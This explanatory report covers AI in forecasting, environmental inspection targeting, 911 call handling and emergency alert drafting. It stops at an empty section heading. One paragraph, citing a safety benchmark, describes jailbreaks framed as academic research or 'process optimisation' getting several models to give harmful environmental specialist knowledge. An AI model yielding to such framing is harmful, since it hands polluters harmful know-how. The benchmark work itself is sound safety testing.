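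Hurricane intensity is hard to forecast partly because data are scarce. Many important stages of a hurricane's development take place over open ocean, where there are few direct observations (Kieu, 2026, *Why AI has trouble predicting the fury of hurricane intensity*). Hurricanes can also change fast. In September 2026 Hurricane Polo went from a tropical storm to Category 5, the highest class, in 24 hours. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, report that AI models persistently underestimate storm strength. Lowry found that one such model, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), forecast intensity less accurately than a simple historical average. In August the centre introduced a correction, but so far only for the model's single forecast, not its ensemble.

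DeepMind's hurricane model does better because its developers also trained it on records of nearly 5,000 past storms. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) tested it on rapid intensification, a rise in wind speed of at least 30 knots in 24 hours. They scored each model by dividing its correct forecasts by the total of its correct forecasts, false alarms and misses. Leading models had scored just under 0.3, and the new one reached 0.5, which still means one false alarm or miss for every correct forecast.

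### Why the official forecast stays human

In *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, The Straits Times, November 2026), NHC operations chief Dan Brown says hurricane specialists compare several of these models, judge which ones best capture the current storm, and blend those. They also look at live aircraft and satellite data, which Brown says an algorithm does not do. In 2026 the center added DeepMind's model to some of the automatic averages that the specialists consult.

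Blending forecasts works because the models make different errors. In a simulation by Alet and colleagues, adding their AI model to the National Hurricane Center's standard averages improved track forecasts by 28% on average and intensity forecasts by 6%. At longer range, the center's intensity average without the AI model was more accurate than the AI model alone.

In 2025, an AI model influenced the human forecast for Hurricane Melissa. About three days before the storm struck Jamaica, DeepMind's ensemble made forecasters unusually confident that Melissa would intensify rapidly. Freedman (2025), in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*, reports that the National Hurricane Center then predicted a Category 5 storm while Melissa was still in Category 1, which the center had never done before. Wallace Hogsett, the center's science and operations officer, warned against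 judging a model by one storm, and says in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* that traditional models did better in other cases.

Lowry accepts that NHC gives up some accuracy for consistency, so human adjustments may seem harmful if the model's tracks are better. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors, but its forecasts jumped back and forth while the official track moved steadily east. Consistency matters because a county can't order an evacuation, cancel it six hours later and then order it again. But forecasters who wait to see whether a jump is real will sometimes issue warnings late.

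### Events beyond the training data

The most violent hurricanes are too few to show how a model handles events that exceed anything in its training data, but temperature records provide a much larger sample. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, identified the hottest, coldest and windiest values for each grid cell and calendar month between 1979 and 2017, then collected the cases from 2018 and 2020 that broke these records. They counted 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020. These records are not independent, because one heatwave breaks records in many neighbouring cells.

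One study compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model. Across all weather in 2020, most of the AI models had smaller errors than HRES, but for record-breaking weather HRES was better at almost every lead time. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated temperatures during record heat. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken. They also tended to fail on the same events, so checking one against another would have helped a forecaster little.

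All three models, however, produce a single forecast, and training pushes that forecast towards the middle of the possible outcomes. Suppose half the plausible futures reach 34 °C, the other half reach 42 °C, and the record is 40 °C. A model trained to minimise squared error will forecast 38 °C, which is below the record, even though the chance of breaking the record is 50%. In Tandon (2026), *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, the researcher Leonardo Olivetti calls the three models an older generation.

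*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested ensembles instead, using temperatures over land in 2022. It compared ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with two from DeepMind, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2 (the model with the 32 random numbers). The middle column of the table gives the range across forecasts from 12 hours to five days ahead, and the last column is for three days ahead. A ratio above 1 means the ensemble predicted records too rarely.

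| Ensemble | Records hotter than every member | Records observed / records forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| Physics-based, with statistical correction | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 0.97 |

The AI ensembles were far better than the uncorrected physics-based one. A standard correction, fitted to past errors, let the physics-based ensemble reach the extreme temperatures too, but also made it forecast too many records. On 19 July 2022, when London passed its previous record, the temperature was higher than any member of the physics-based ensemble had forecast 36 hours earlier. The AI ensembles gave substantial probability to temperatures near the true value.

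The results were weaker when checked against weather stations. At 5,778 stations, 50–52% of heat records were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble. Some of the gap between forecasts and station readings may arise because a thermometer measures one spot and a grid cell averages over many kilometres, but the local temperature is what affects people. The AI advantage also varied by region. WeatherNext 2 improved on the physics-based ensemble's score for record heat by more than 30% in Asia, while WeatherGen barely improved on it in Australia.

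Alet and colleagues at DeepMind reject the general view that machine learning does badly on extremes. They argue that ensembles avoid the smoothing of single forecasts and that training on past storms makes up for the shortage of extreme cases. Dumé (2026) reports in *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* that Zhang's group is now testing ensembles too and suspects that they have similar limits. The results from Wessel and colleagues count against that suspicion for heat, but they cover one year and one variable, and ECMWF has since upgraded its ensemble. Neither study tested extreme rain.

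A later paper by Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026), complicates the first comparison. It found that the ranking of single forecasts depends on the scoring method. HRES tended to score better when only extremes that occurred were counted, while the AI models generally scored better when false alarms were also penalised. The AI models' errors were mostly missed events and those of HRES were mostly false alarms, so the better model for a warning office depends on which error does more harm.

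### When to act on a probability

A simple rule makes that comparison. Let C be the cost of acting, such as clearing a campsite, and L the loss that acting avoids if the hazard arrives. Acting costs C every time. Doing nothing costs L with probability p, or p × L on average. Acting is therefore cheaper when

C < p × L, or p > C / L

With C = 1 and L = 20, the threshold is 5%. Suppose the model forecasts a 3% chance of a hazard on each of 100 days, but hazards occur on eight of them. An official who follows the rule does nothing and expects to lose 3 × 20 = 60. The actual loss is 8 × 20 = 160, whereas acting on all 100 days would have cost 100. All eight hazards are missed alarms, although the official applied the rule correctly each time.

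L includes only the loss that action can still prevent. Once the roads have flooded, an evacuation order saves few people, so L is small and the threshold rises. C and L differ between users. A hospital that needs two days to move its patients should act at a lower probability than a beach café that can close in ten minutes. Where lives are at stake, setting L is a political judgement that a software supplier has no authority to make.

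A small ensemble can put the forecast probability on the wrong side of a threshold by chance. If the true probability is 8% and the model is perfect, a 50-member ensemble will still show the hazard in two or fewer members about 23% of the time, giving the official a probability of 4% or less. With 1,000 members, the forecast would almost never be that low. Alet and colleagues found that large ensembles helped most when the cost of acting was tiny compared with the loss. At C / L = 0.001, a 1,000-member forecast seven days ahead was worth more than a 50-member forecast five days ahead.

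### Why most alarms for rare hazards are false

Suppose an AI system checks a river gauge every hour for signs of a flash flood. It makes 10,000 checks in just under 14 months, and ten of those hours contain a real event. The system detects 95% of real events and raises a false alarm in 1% of quiet hours.

True alarms: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

False alarms: 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9

Only about 9% of the alarms are real. A buyer who hears "95% detection, 1% false alarms" could easily expect most alarms to be real by mistaking the 1%, which is the share of quiet hours that trigger an alarm, for the share of alarms that are false.

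The system may still be worth having. With C = 1 and L = 20, responding to all 109 alarms costs 109 and avoids a loss of 190. If L is only 10, the response costs more than it saves. If a second detector with the same accuracy and fully independent errors had to agree with the first, false alarms would fall to about one, but the system would miss another half an event on average. If both detectors use the same faulty gauge, the second adds almost nothing.

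### Do people stop listening?

The calculation above assumes that people respond to the hundredth alarm as they did to the first. Researchers have tested this assumption mainly on tornado and hurricane warnings, and their results conflict.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, studied US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that they killed more people in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. Expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher when that share was one standard deviation higher.

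Other studies find that false alarms have little or no effect on how people respond to warnings. *Crying Wolf* (Dow and Cutter, 1998), a survey of coastal residents after two hurricanes threatened the Carolinas in 1996, found that earlier false alarms had little influence on whether people left. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a survey of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, found that a county's actual record of false alarms did not predict whether people took shelter, and that those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter.

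The casualty study measures the most important outcome, but areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that its analysis did not account for. The surveys rely on what people say they did or would do. An agency therefore has weak grounds for raising its warning threshold, and missing more events, merely because it fears that people will stop listening. It may do better to publish the probability. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) used a laboratory game about salting icy roads and found that slightly lowering the false alarm rate made no significant difference, while adding a probability to the forecast improved both compliance and decisions.

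### An LLM's stated confidence

A duty officer can also paste a bulletin into a chatbot and ask how likely the river is to flood. The chatbot may answer "5%", which looks like an ensemble's output but wasn't calculated from flood simulations. Asking 50 times gives a spread of answers, but the spread comes from randomness in how an LLM generates text, not from 50 possible states of the river.

Tests confirm that such numbers can be badly wrong. A chatbot with even the smallest bias towards "yes" that Spiro measured would put a true 3% chance of flooding at about 10%, twice the 5% threshold. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* that models asked for their confidence in an answer tended to overstate it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that a model's internal probabilities can be well calibrated on exam questions after the first stage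 of training, but much less so after the later stage that turns it into an assistant.

These are older models, and newer ones may do better. An agency could correct an LLM's percentages if it had a long record, for each hazard, of those percentages and what happened. But a new model version or a reworded question could make that record worthless. As with an air quality index, it is safer to have software insert the ensemble's probability into the LLM's text, with the forecast model's name and run time.

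### Rules to settle before the storm

The officials responsible for the decision should set the threshold when no storm is near and nobody is pressing them to wait. They have to specify the event, place, period and model, for example "a 5% chance of hurricane-force winds at the harbour within 72 hours, according to the 1,000-member ensemble". An official may depart from the threshold but should record the reason. Officials also need to review the threshold whenever the model changes, since 5% from a new version may not mean the same as 5% from the old one.

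Physics-based models should keep running alongside AI models. Erich Fischer, one of Zhang's co-authors, told Tandon that their study was a "warning shot" against replacing the older models too quickly. The newer ensemble results weaken the claim that physics-based models are better on extremes, but a second method with different errors is still valuable. The two methods are not fully independent. In the tests by Wessel and colleagues, both kinds of model started from ECMWF's estimate of the current atmosphere, so a serious error in that estimate could cause errors in both forecasts.

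Calibration checks need to cover each region and severity level separately, because a good global average can hide poor calibration in one of them. DeepMind's hurricane ensemble, for example, is well calibrated overall but slightly overconfident about the strongest winds. If a model gives a 3% chance to events that happen 8% of the time, an office needs roughly 100 such forecasts to be fairly sure that something is wrong, which takes a decade at ten a year. Developers can update AI models within weeks or months, long before such a check is complete, so the office should ask them to run each new version on past events before the office relies on its percentages.

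Officials need a default action for when the models disagree. Suppose the AI ensemble gives a 9% chance of the hazard, the physics-based ensemble gives 2%, and the threshold for acting is 5%. For cheap steps that are easy to undo, such as calling in staff or opening a shelter, the higher figure should be enough. A full evacuation carries dangers of its own, so officials might use the average, here 5.5%, or wait six hours for the next run if that still leaves time to get everyone out. They also need a default for when an AI forecast doesn't arrive on time, as Cangialosi and colleagues note happened with some models in 2025. The office should then base its decision on the physics-based ensemble alone.

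## Deciding where inspectors and emergency crews are sent

An inspector can visit only one factory at a time, and a dispatcher can answer only one call. Environmental agencies therefore rank sites and inspect those near the top, and emergency call centres sort calls by urgency. AI now does part of both jobs. Some of the tools are generative and others only compute a score, but both kinds can fail in the same way.

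An agency that judges a ranking by its inspection records will see most of the false alarms but almost none of the missed violators. Inspectors visit the factories ranked near the top, and when they find no violation, they record a false alarm. Nobody visits a polluting factory ranked near the bottom, so the agency's files look the same as if that factory were clean.

### How a ranking repeats old blind spots

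Suppose a state has 500 sites in the north and 500 in the south, and 20% of the sites in each region break the rules. The agency's office is in the north, so its staff make 90 of the year's 100 inspections there. They find 18 violators in the north and two in the south.

A careless developer might train a model on the full list of sites and count every site without a recorded violation as clean. The violation rate would then be 18 / 500 = 3.6% in the north and 2 / 500 = 0.4% in the south, so northern sites would look nine times as risky. If the agency then made all of next year's inspections in the north, it would find about 20 violators there and none in the south. The new data would seem to confirm the ranking, while about 100 southern sites would continue their violations undetected.

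A better model learns only from inspected sites. It estimates a violation rate of 18 / 90 = 20% in the north and 2 / 10 = 20% in the south, which is correct. But the southern figure comes from only ten visits, and ten visits would find no violators about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). The model could then score the whole south as safe. The agency would stop going there and never collect the data that could correct the mistake.

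### EPA's hazardous waste model

EPA worked with university researchers on a model that predicts which sites have severe violations of hazardous waste rules. Slides from the University of Chicago (2019) describe training it on 15 years of records. Those records covered only about 2% of sites, according to *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment?*, the researchers' summary of the project. The researchers estimated that the model would raise by 46% the share of inspections that uncover a severe violation, but they did not know whether that would hold for the other sites.

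In a field test, EPA and the model each chose half of the facilities to inspect. Inspections chosen by the model found severe violations at a 79% higher rate, according to a seminar notice on Bay Area Science. If EPA's choices had turned up ten severe violations per 100 visits, the model's would have turned up about 18. *Increasing Inspection Efficiency using Machine Learning*, a page by the model's developers at E&E Lab, reports a gain of 82% and says EPA decided to use the approach nationwide.

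The trial is good evidence that the model chooses sites better than EPA's usual methods did. It shows much less about violators that both the model and EPA miss, because inspectors went only to sites that one or the other had picked.

Agencies have a strong reason to want such tools, because they have too few inspectors. EPA expects inspectors to visit 20% of large quantity generators, the businesses that produce the most hazardous waste, each year, and so all of them within five years (Mitchell Williams' *Evaluation of Trends in Resource Conservation and Recovery Act State-Level Enforcement Data*, a law firm's summary of a watchdog report). Borst (2026), in *Watchdog*, reports that EPA and the states visited only 5,499 of 6,827 between 2020 and 2024 and found violations at 4,661, or 85% of those visited. If the 1,328 sites they didn't visit broke the rules as often, more than 1,100 of them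 had unrecorded violations. The model predicts severe violations because violations of any kind are so common that ranking sites by them would hardly shorten the list.

Regulators can inspect fewer than 10% of the more than 300,000 facilities covered by the Clean Water Act each year (Stanford News, 2018). The hazardous waste team has also built a model for air pollution and estimates that it could almost double the detection of violations. J-PAL's *The Robot Made Me Do It* describes a proposed trial that would give inspectors access to the model's risk scores in stages.

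### What EPA's inventory lists

EPA also publishes a yearly list of its AI uses. The 2025 edition came out in February 2026, according to EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* page. National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA's Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026) counts 82 numbered items, some not public, and notes that the list mixes working tools with pilots, plans and retired projects. The table shows the uses closest to enforcement and some that sort documents. The published descriptions don't always name the type of AI, so the last column is partly inferred from what each task requires.

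| Item | Task | Stage | Generative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 | Prioritises large hazardous waste generators for inspection | Deployed | Probably not; it predicts from past compliance data |
| 43 | Reviews documents, photos, videos and leases for breaches of lead-paint rules | Planned | Unclear for the review; yes for any drafting |
| 46 | Picks out segments of surveillance video for EPA's agents | Pilot | Probably not |
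| 57 | Summarises public comments and drafts replies | Pilot | Yes |
| 66 | Identifies "substantive material" in public comments | Planned | Unclear; EPA calls it language processing |
| 76 | Ranks scientific papers for reviews of air standards | Deployed | No; it only ranks |

Item 78 closely resembles the university model. It is the only deployed tool that EPA classifies as high-impact, the federal category for AI with significant effects on rights or safety.

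The lead-paint tool would search for descriptions of renovation work and for leases that break the rules on disclosing lead. EPA intends to use AI later to draft enforcement actions too, and to leave the final decision to its staff. A draft could accuse a landlord of something the documents don't show, but the landlord and an EPA lawyer would both read it. An error in the search is more likely to go unnoticed, because if the tool wrongly passes a lease, probably nobody reads it again. Items 66 and 76 carry the same risk on a smaller scale, because a comment or paper that the software sets aside may go unread.

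EPA emphasises that inspectors make the final enforcement decisions, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, which asks how the agency will document AI's influence on inspection priorities. Inspectors can decide only the cases that reach them. The campaign group PEER (2026) objects that EPA has not explained in detail how its AI systems are configured or what safeguards they have, and it has requested records.

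### LLMs on enforcement cases

An agency could also give an LLM the whole case file. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* with 2,521 items built from real enforcement materials on water, air and solid waste pollution, such as complaints, inspection records, monitoring reports and penalty decisions. The 14 tasks cover three stages of a case. Before an inspection, officers check complaints, look for anomalies and plan the visit. During the investigation, they question people and assemble the evidence. Afterwards, they choose and justify a penalty. For open-ended tasks, another LLM graded the responses against a reference answer and a marking guide that people had reviewed.

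The table gives scores out of 100 on half of the tasks for five leading models. The other four are Qwen3.7 Max, two smaller Qwen models and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

| Stage | Task | GPT-5.5 | Other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Check a complaint | 63.9 | 52.8–83.9 |
| Before | Plan an inspection | 86.9 | 27.8–49.4 |
| During | Extract facts from evidence | 97.3 | 66.5–84.1 |
| During | Spot contradictions | 26.4 | 22.5–29.1 |
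| During | Combine several pieces of evidence | 23.6 | 30.8–49.5 |
| After | Identify the type of penalty | 88.9 | 82.8–89.4 |
| After | Decide the penalty | 55.9 | 50.8–67.8 |

GPT-5.5 was excellent at extracting facts from documents but poor at noticing when they conflicted. In one case about agricultural wastewater, the models had to consider together where the sample came from, whether the facility was running and how a rapid test was done. An LLM that can't do this may accept a log in which a company recorded that its treatment plant ran all night, even if the electricity bill in the same file shows that it didn't. It would then describe the site as compliant, and an office that relied on the summary would move on to the next file.

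The complaint scores matter most for missed cases, because when the model rejects a complaint, an office may close it without sending anyone. A single score doesn't separate missed cases from wasted visits, so an agency would need to count the two separately.

Buying a larger model won't necessarily help. GPT-5.5 had the best overall score but the lowest of the five for combining evidence, and one of the smaller Qwen models scored more than twice as high on that task. Letting a model reason at length before it answers doesn't always help either. It raised DeepSeek V4-Pro's score for checking complaints by 31.7 points but lowered another model's score for detecting anomalies by 23.3. Newer models may do better on these tasks. The scores are also somewhat uncertain, since an LLM judge may overlook the same contradictions as the models it grades.

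The companies that inspectors visit can also use these models. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 LLMs for many kinds of unsafe behaviour, including environmental harm. It used ordinary prompts and five kinds of "jailbreak", a prompt that tries to get past a model's safety training. Jailbreaks had an especially strong effect in the environmental category, where several models gave out potentially harmful specialist knowledge when a request was presented as academic research or process optimisation. A plant manager who asks how to "optimise" waste disposal might therefore get advice that a plainer request would not have produced. The benchmark tests whether models give harmful help, so a safe score is no evidence that a model can recognise illegal dumping in a case file.

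### AI on emergency and non-emergency lines

Onondaga County in New York, which includes Syracuse, uses AI from the company Prepared in its 911 centre. Central Current's *Onondaga County begins using AI to translate, transcribe and summarize 911 calls* reports that the software writes summaries and live transcripts of emergency calls, and that the county plans to add live translation. Call-takers still write the messages that go to emergency crews. Calls to the centre's ordinary ten-digit numbers go to an AI bot, which should pass the caller to a person if it detects key emergency words or scenarios.

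Minutes from Onondaga County (2025) describe a fourth use, quality control. Staff may wait weeks or months to see reports on their calls, but the software can check during a call whether they have asked the required questions.

The main argument for these systems is staff shortages. Onondaga's centre received 523,660 emergency calls in 2024 and took 9.78 seconds on average to answer, according to *Workplace Reclassifications & Advancing Technological Infrastructures in 911 Operations*. Neighbouring Cayuga County was scheduling dispatchers for 16-hour double shifts in October 2026 and logged 311 hours of overtime in the first two weeks of the month (*Cayuga County 911 dispatchers face double shifts as another employee resigns* (2026)). Tired people make mistakes, so centres without AI also miss emergencies.

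AI can take over many calls. CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* reports that a voice assistant in Lake County, Indiana, answered more than 35,000 non-emergency calls in six months. Another in Craighead County, Arkansas, took nearly 5,000 calls in about its first two months and handled over half of them without a dispatcher.

These figures measure workload, and there is much less evidence on accuracy. Taylor reports in *AI cut Arkansas dispatchers' call load by 56%* that the Craighead system at first told some people who reported car crashes to file a report online, although the county always sends an officer to a crash. Dispatchers noticed these errors and passed them to administrators to fix. Until someone notices the error, a misdirected call probably counts towards the 56%, because no dispatcher handled it.

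Trigger words are a weak defence because callers may not use them. In Craighead they include "emergency", "breathing" and "fire", and WRVO's *Oneida County uses AI to enhance 911 operations* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in another New York county. A man who says his wife is "talking funny and can't lift her arm" may be describing a stroke. The software also has to recognise the words correctly. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America told Central Current that AI transcription is more likely to miss what people say when they are rushed, crying or on speakerphone, and that he would be very worried about missed emergencies if a bot sorted emergency calls.

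Aliya Bhatia of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned in the same article that AI translation tools trained on few native examples of a language may use outdated words or invent new ones. Many people in Onondaga County with limited English speak Ukrainian, Nepali or Burmese. The county is keeping its contract for live interpreters for now, which also lets it compare their translations with the software's before relying on the software.

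In Seattle, AI already helps sort 911 calls. NewsBreak's *Experts urge review of AI*, a partly machine-written summary, describes software that monitors all of the fire department's medical calls and suggests which callers could go to a nurse line instead of getting immediate help. Dispatchers make the final decision. The system has been in use since 2023, but the University of Washington doctors evaluating it have published no results.

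### The Syracuse lawsuit

In October 2026, the union that represents Onondaga's dispatchers asked a court to stop the county from using AI to answer certain non-emergency calls (Moss, *Dispatchers Union Sues Over AI Handling Some Calls*, 2026). The union, the Civil Service Employees Association, argues that state law prohibits the county from transferring government employees' work to AI software (Police1, *N.Y. dispatcher union sues, alleging AI tool that answers some non-emergency calls*, 2026). It also claims a breach of its labour agreement, according to TheBlaze's *Why organized labor hates innovation* (2026), an opinion column that sides with the county. The column says the routine calls make up roughly a third of the centre's volume and accuses the union of putting jobs ahead of better service.

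The legal claims concern who may do the work, so a ruling for either side might not settle whether the bot is safe. Staffing still affects safety, because dispatchers caught the crash errors in Arkansas, and a centre that used AI to cut staff would have fewer people to catch the next one. Hamilton County, Ohio, is considering a similar system, and a union has written a letter about it. The county told WCPO that any AI would handle only non-emergency calls, and the supplier's chief executive said that anyone who dials 911 gets a human. This protects callers who know they have an emergency more than it protects someone who calls the non-emergency number about a "funny smell" that turns out to be a gas leak.

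### Checking the cases that AI set aside

An agency can find out what its ranking misses by sending inspectors to some sites at random. Suppose it makes 100 inspections a year and reserves ten for sites chosen at random from the 900 that the ranking left out. If the ranked visits find a violator 30% of the time and the random ones 5%, the agency finds two or three fewer violators a year, but it gets an unbiased sample of the sites it would otherwise ignore. The developers can also use the results to train the next model, giving each random visit extra weight because it represents 90 sites.

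Random inspections of low-ranked sites can take years to show whether the ranking is missing violations. Even if 5% of these sites break the rules, ten random visits in the first year have a 60% chance of finding nothing. After five years and 50 visits, that chance falls to 8%. A manager with a backlog may resent these visits, but one who cancels them after a first year with no violations found would have learned very little.

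Random selection can also show whether inspections prevent harm, which a hit rate can't. The US workplace safety regulator assigned some inspections of dangerous workplaces at random. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel) found that inspections reduced serious injuries by 9% on average over the next five years.

Call centres can audit calls much more cheaply because they have recordings. Lake County has a staff member who checks the AI's work. But a small random sample will usually miss rare errors. If the AI closes 2,500 calls and five of them are real emergencies, a reviewer who listens to 100 has about an 82% chance of hearing none of the five. Matching the closed calls with later events would be more efficient. A second call from the same number within the hour, or an ambulance sent to the same address that night, is a good reason to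 play the first recording. The centre should still review a random sample as well, because matching would miss callers who gave up.

Every finding an LLM writes in a case file should link to the page, photo or reading that supports it. Software can then check that a quoted sentence appears in the document, and an inspector can open the link before acting. Links don't show what the LLM left out, so the file should also list the documents it received but didn't cite. Given the scores for spotting contradictions, a person needs to compare the key documents directly, at least before the agency closes a serious complaint. Onondaga's centre similarly saves the recording, the call-taker's notes and the AI transcript separately so that staff can compare them later.

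There is no time to audit a live call, so the bot has to transfer doubtful calls at once. It can't rely on an LLM's stated confidence to identify them, for the same reason that a flood forecaster can't. It is safer for the bot to handle only a short list of requests, such as parking tickets and copies of records, and transfer all other callers to a person than to transfer only those who use trigger words. The bot also transfers anyone who asks for a person, speaks a language that the county hasn't tested or has to repeat an answer. This rule saves fewer hours than the Arkansas system did, and it works only if somebody is free to answer. A bot can talk to dozens of callers at once, so a storm could produce dozens of transfers in the same minute, and the centre needs a plan for which to answer first.

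## Writing warnings and answering the public's questions

Once officials decide to warn the public, someone has to write the message, often within minutes and in no more than 360 characters. Residents who receive it may then ask a chatbot whether the danger is real and what to do. Generative AI can introduce errors into both the official message and the chatbot's answers.

### What a warning has to contain

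Sutton (2025) told the US Congress in *Effective Alerts and Warnings* that every warning needs five elements: the sender, the hazard, the location, the timing, and what people should do to protect themselves. A good alert also includes where to find updates, because conditions change after it goes out.

Most alerts written by people lack at least one of the five elements. In *A Decade of Wireless Emergency Alerts*, Olson, Sutton and colleagues (2023) examined 6,080 alerts that US authorities sent to mobile phones from 2012 to 2022 and found all five elements in only 8.5%. The sample excluded National Weather Service (NWS) messages and alerts about missing people. Olson's slide presentation on the same data, also titled *A Decade of Wireless Emergency Alerts*, gives separate figures for the two message lengths the system allows.

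| Element | 90-character alerts | 360-character alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Place | 81% | 92% |
| Hazard | 70% | 81% |
| Action | 64% | 88% |
| Time | 33% | 54% |
| Sender | 27% | 52% |
| All five | 3% | 21% |

Longer alerts are better, but almost four in five still leave something out. The sender is most often missing, and people use it to judge whether a message is genuine. In May 2026, police in Austin, Texas, told nearly 52,000 residents to shelter from a "dangerous violent person with warrants". According to KEDT's *Austin Police commit to making emergency alerts clearer after confusing, 'spammy' texts* (2026), one recipient thought the text was fake because it didn't mention Austin, and others thought its link was spam.

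Official jargon can be as harmful as missing information. Sutton reports that many people in one study could not tell whether an "evacuation warning" or an "evacuation order" meant they should leave now. A few weeks after California's Thomas Fire of 2017, heavy rain threatened Montecito with mudslides, and the county told people in the "voluntary evacuation zone" to stay alert and be ready to leave. According to Grist, an environmental magazine, most of them should have left at once, and the mudslide killed 23 people.

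Agencies need little training to send phone alerts through the federal system. One employee has to take a two-hour online course, and one has to show that they can send a message. The monthly proficiency test checks only whether staff can operate the software, so a message that reads "Test, Test, Test" passes.

### The Los Angeles alert of January 2025

Software that contains no generative AI can also turn a correct decision into a false alarm. At 3:56 p.m. on 9 January 2025, Los Angeles County sent an evacuation warning meant for people near the Kenneth Fire to nearly 10 million people. *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire* (Office of Congressman Robert Garcia, 2025) reports that the alerting software, made by Genasys, had failed to upload the outline of the evacuation area, probably because of a network disruption. The software did not warn staff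 that the outline was missing, and the alert went to the whole county.

The alert's wording made the mistake worse. It announced an evacuation warning "in your area", according to Campus Safety's *False Los Angeles Wildfire Evacuation Warnings Spark Panic* (2025), so a reader in Long Beach, miles from the fire, could not tell that it was meant for someone else. Staff cancelled the alert in under three minutes, but the corrected message took another 20 minutes. KNX News' *L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency* reports that officials broadly acknowledged the error made later alerts less credible.

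Los Angeles County (2025) told Congress in a letter that Genasys could not reproduce the fault. The software now warns staff when an alert is about to go to the whole county, and the county has added the date and time to its message templates. A time stamp would have helped in January, because some phones kept receiving alerts for days after they had ended.

People also make such errors without software. In 2018 an employee in Hawaii sent a false missile alert during a drill, and the state took 38 minutes to retract it (Murthy, Krishna and colleagues, 2019, *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions*).

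### The San Juan River alert

In October 2026, the San Juan River at Farmington, New Mexico, rose from about 3.5 feet early on a Thursday to a record 14 feet the next day. KSUT's *After torrential flooding, San Juan County, New Mexico, faces new hazards* (2026) reports that crews rescued between 200 and 300 county residents, some from rooftops by helicopter. Grist gave Sutton an alert that apparently dates from this flood, and Sutton asked a model from EM1, a startup that sells AI software to emergency managers, to assess and revise it.

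| Element | County's alert | EM1 model's revision |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | None | "San Juan County" |
| Hazard | "Breeched banks. The water is rising." | "Floodwater is rising" |
| Place | None | "near [location]" |
| Who should act | Not stated | "People in [evacuation area]" |
| Action | "EVACUATE NOW" | "LEAVE NOW for higher ground", and keep out of floodwater |
| Shelter | McGee Park, for people, pets and "RV" | McGee Park, for people and pets |
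| Updates | None | "Check [official update source]" |

Sutton considered the revision far better, and its placeholders are one of its strengths. The model used them because the county's text named no neighbourhood, evacuation area or website. A guess could have sent people away from the wrong neighbourhood, and an officer in a hurry would notice an empty bracket much sooner than a plausible but wrong place name.

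An officer would need to check what the revision adds and omits. It names San Juan County as the sender, which the original did not, and Grist doesn't explain whether Sutton supplied the name or the model inferred it. The name fits here, but a model that infers the sender could name the wrong agency. The revision also drops the note about recreational vehicles, which some evacuees might have needed.

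Part of the revision's improvement probably comes from its greater length. The original is 90 characters long without its final full stop, so its writer may have cut words to fit the 90-character limit. The revision is about 240 characters long before anyone fills in the brackets. A trained officer with 360 characters and a checklist might have done as well.

The broader claim that AI writes better alerts than people comes from EM1, whose executives told Grist that their model already outperforms almost any human emergency manager. They based this on the company's own tests. EM1 also trained the model on Sutton's research, so Sutton was judging the revision by standards the model had learned from that research. RAND's *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* suggests an independent body to evaluate such products for agencies. EM1 has contracts with about a hundred government agencies and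 school districts, but none of them uses the model to automate extreme weather alerts.

### Emergency managers who use chatbots unofficially

Many emergency managers already use ordinary chatbots. Most agencies forbid generative AI, but the experts Grist interviewed were certain staff use it anyway, and one said they do so through personal or free accounts. People who attend Sutton's training sessions often bring good alerts they drafted in seconds with ChatGPT or Gemini.

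Rob Dale, who runs emergency management in Ingham County, Michigan, told Grist that an AI would probably write a better alert than an official who last sent one 15 years ago and now faces a chemical plume with the phone ringing. Dale would let a chatbot draft the alert but would want to control its release. A chatbot can also turn jargon into plain English. *Alert! Crafting evidence-based warning messages with Generative AI*, by Snair, Miller and Erwin, includes a simulated alert that tells people to "initiate SIP protocols", meaning shelter in place.

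Inexperienced officials gain the most from AI help and are the least able to spot its mistakes. An approved tool that logs each request and answer would probably be safer than a ban that staff ignore.

### A hurricane graphic and a map of invented towns

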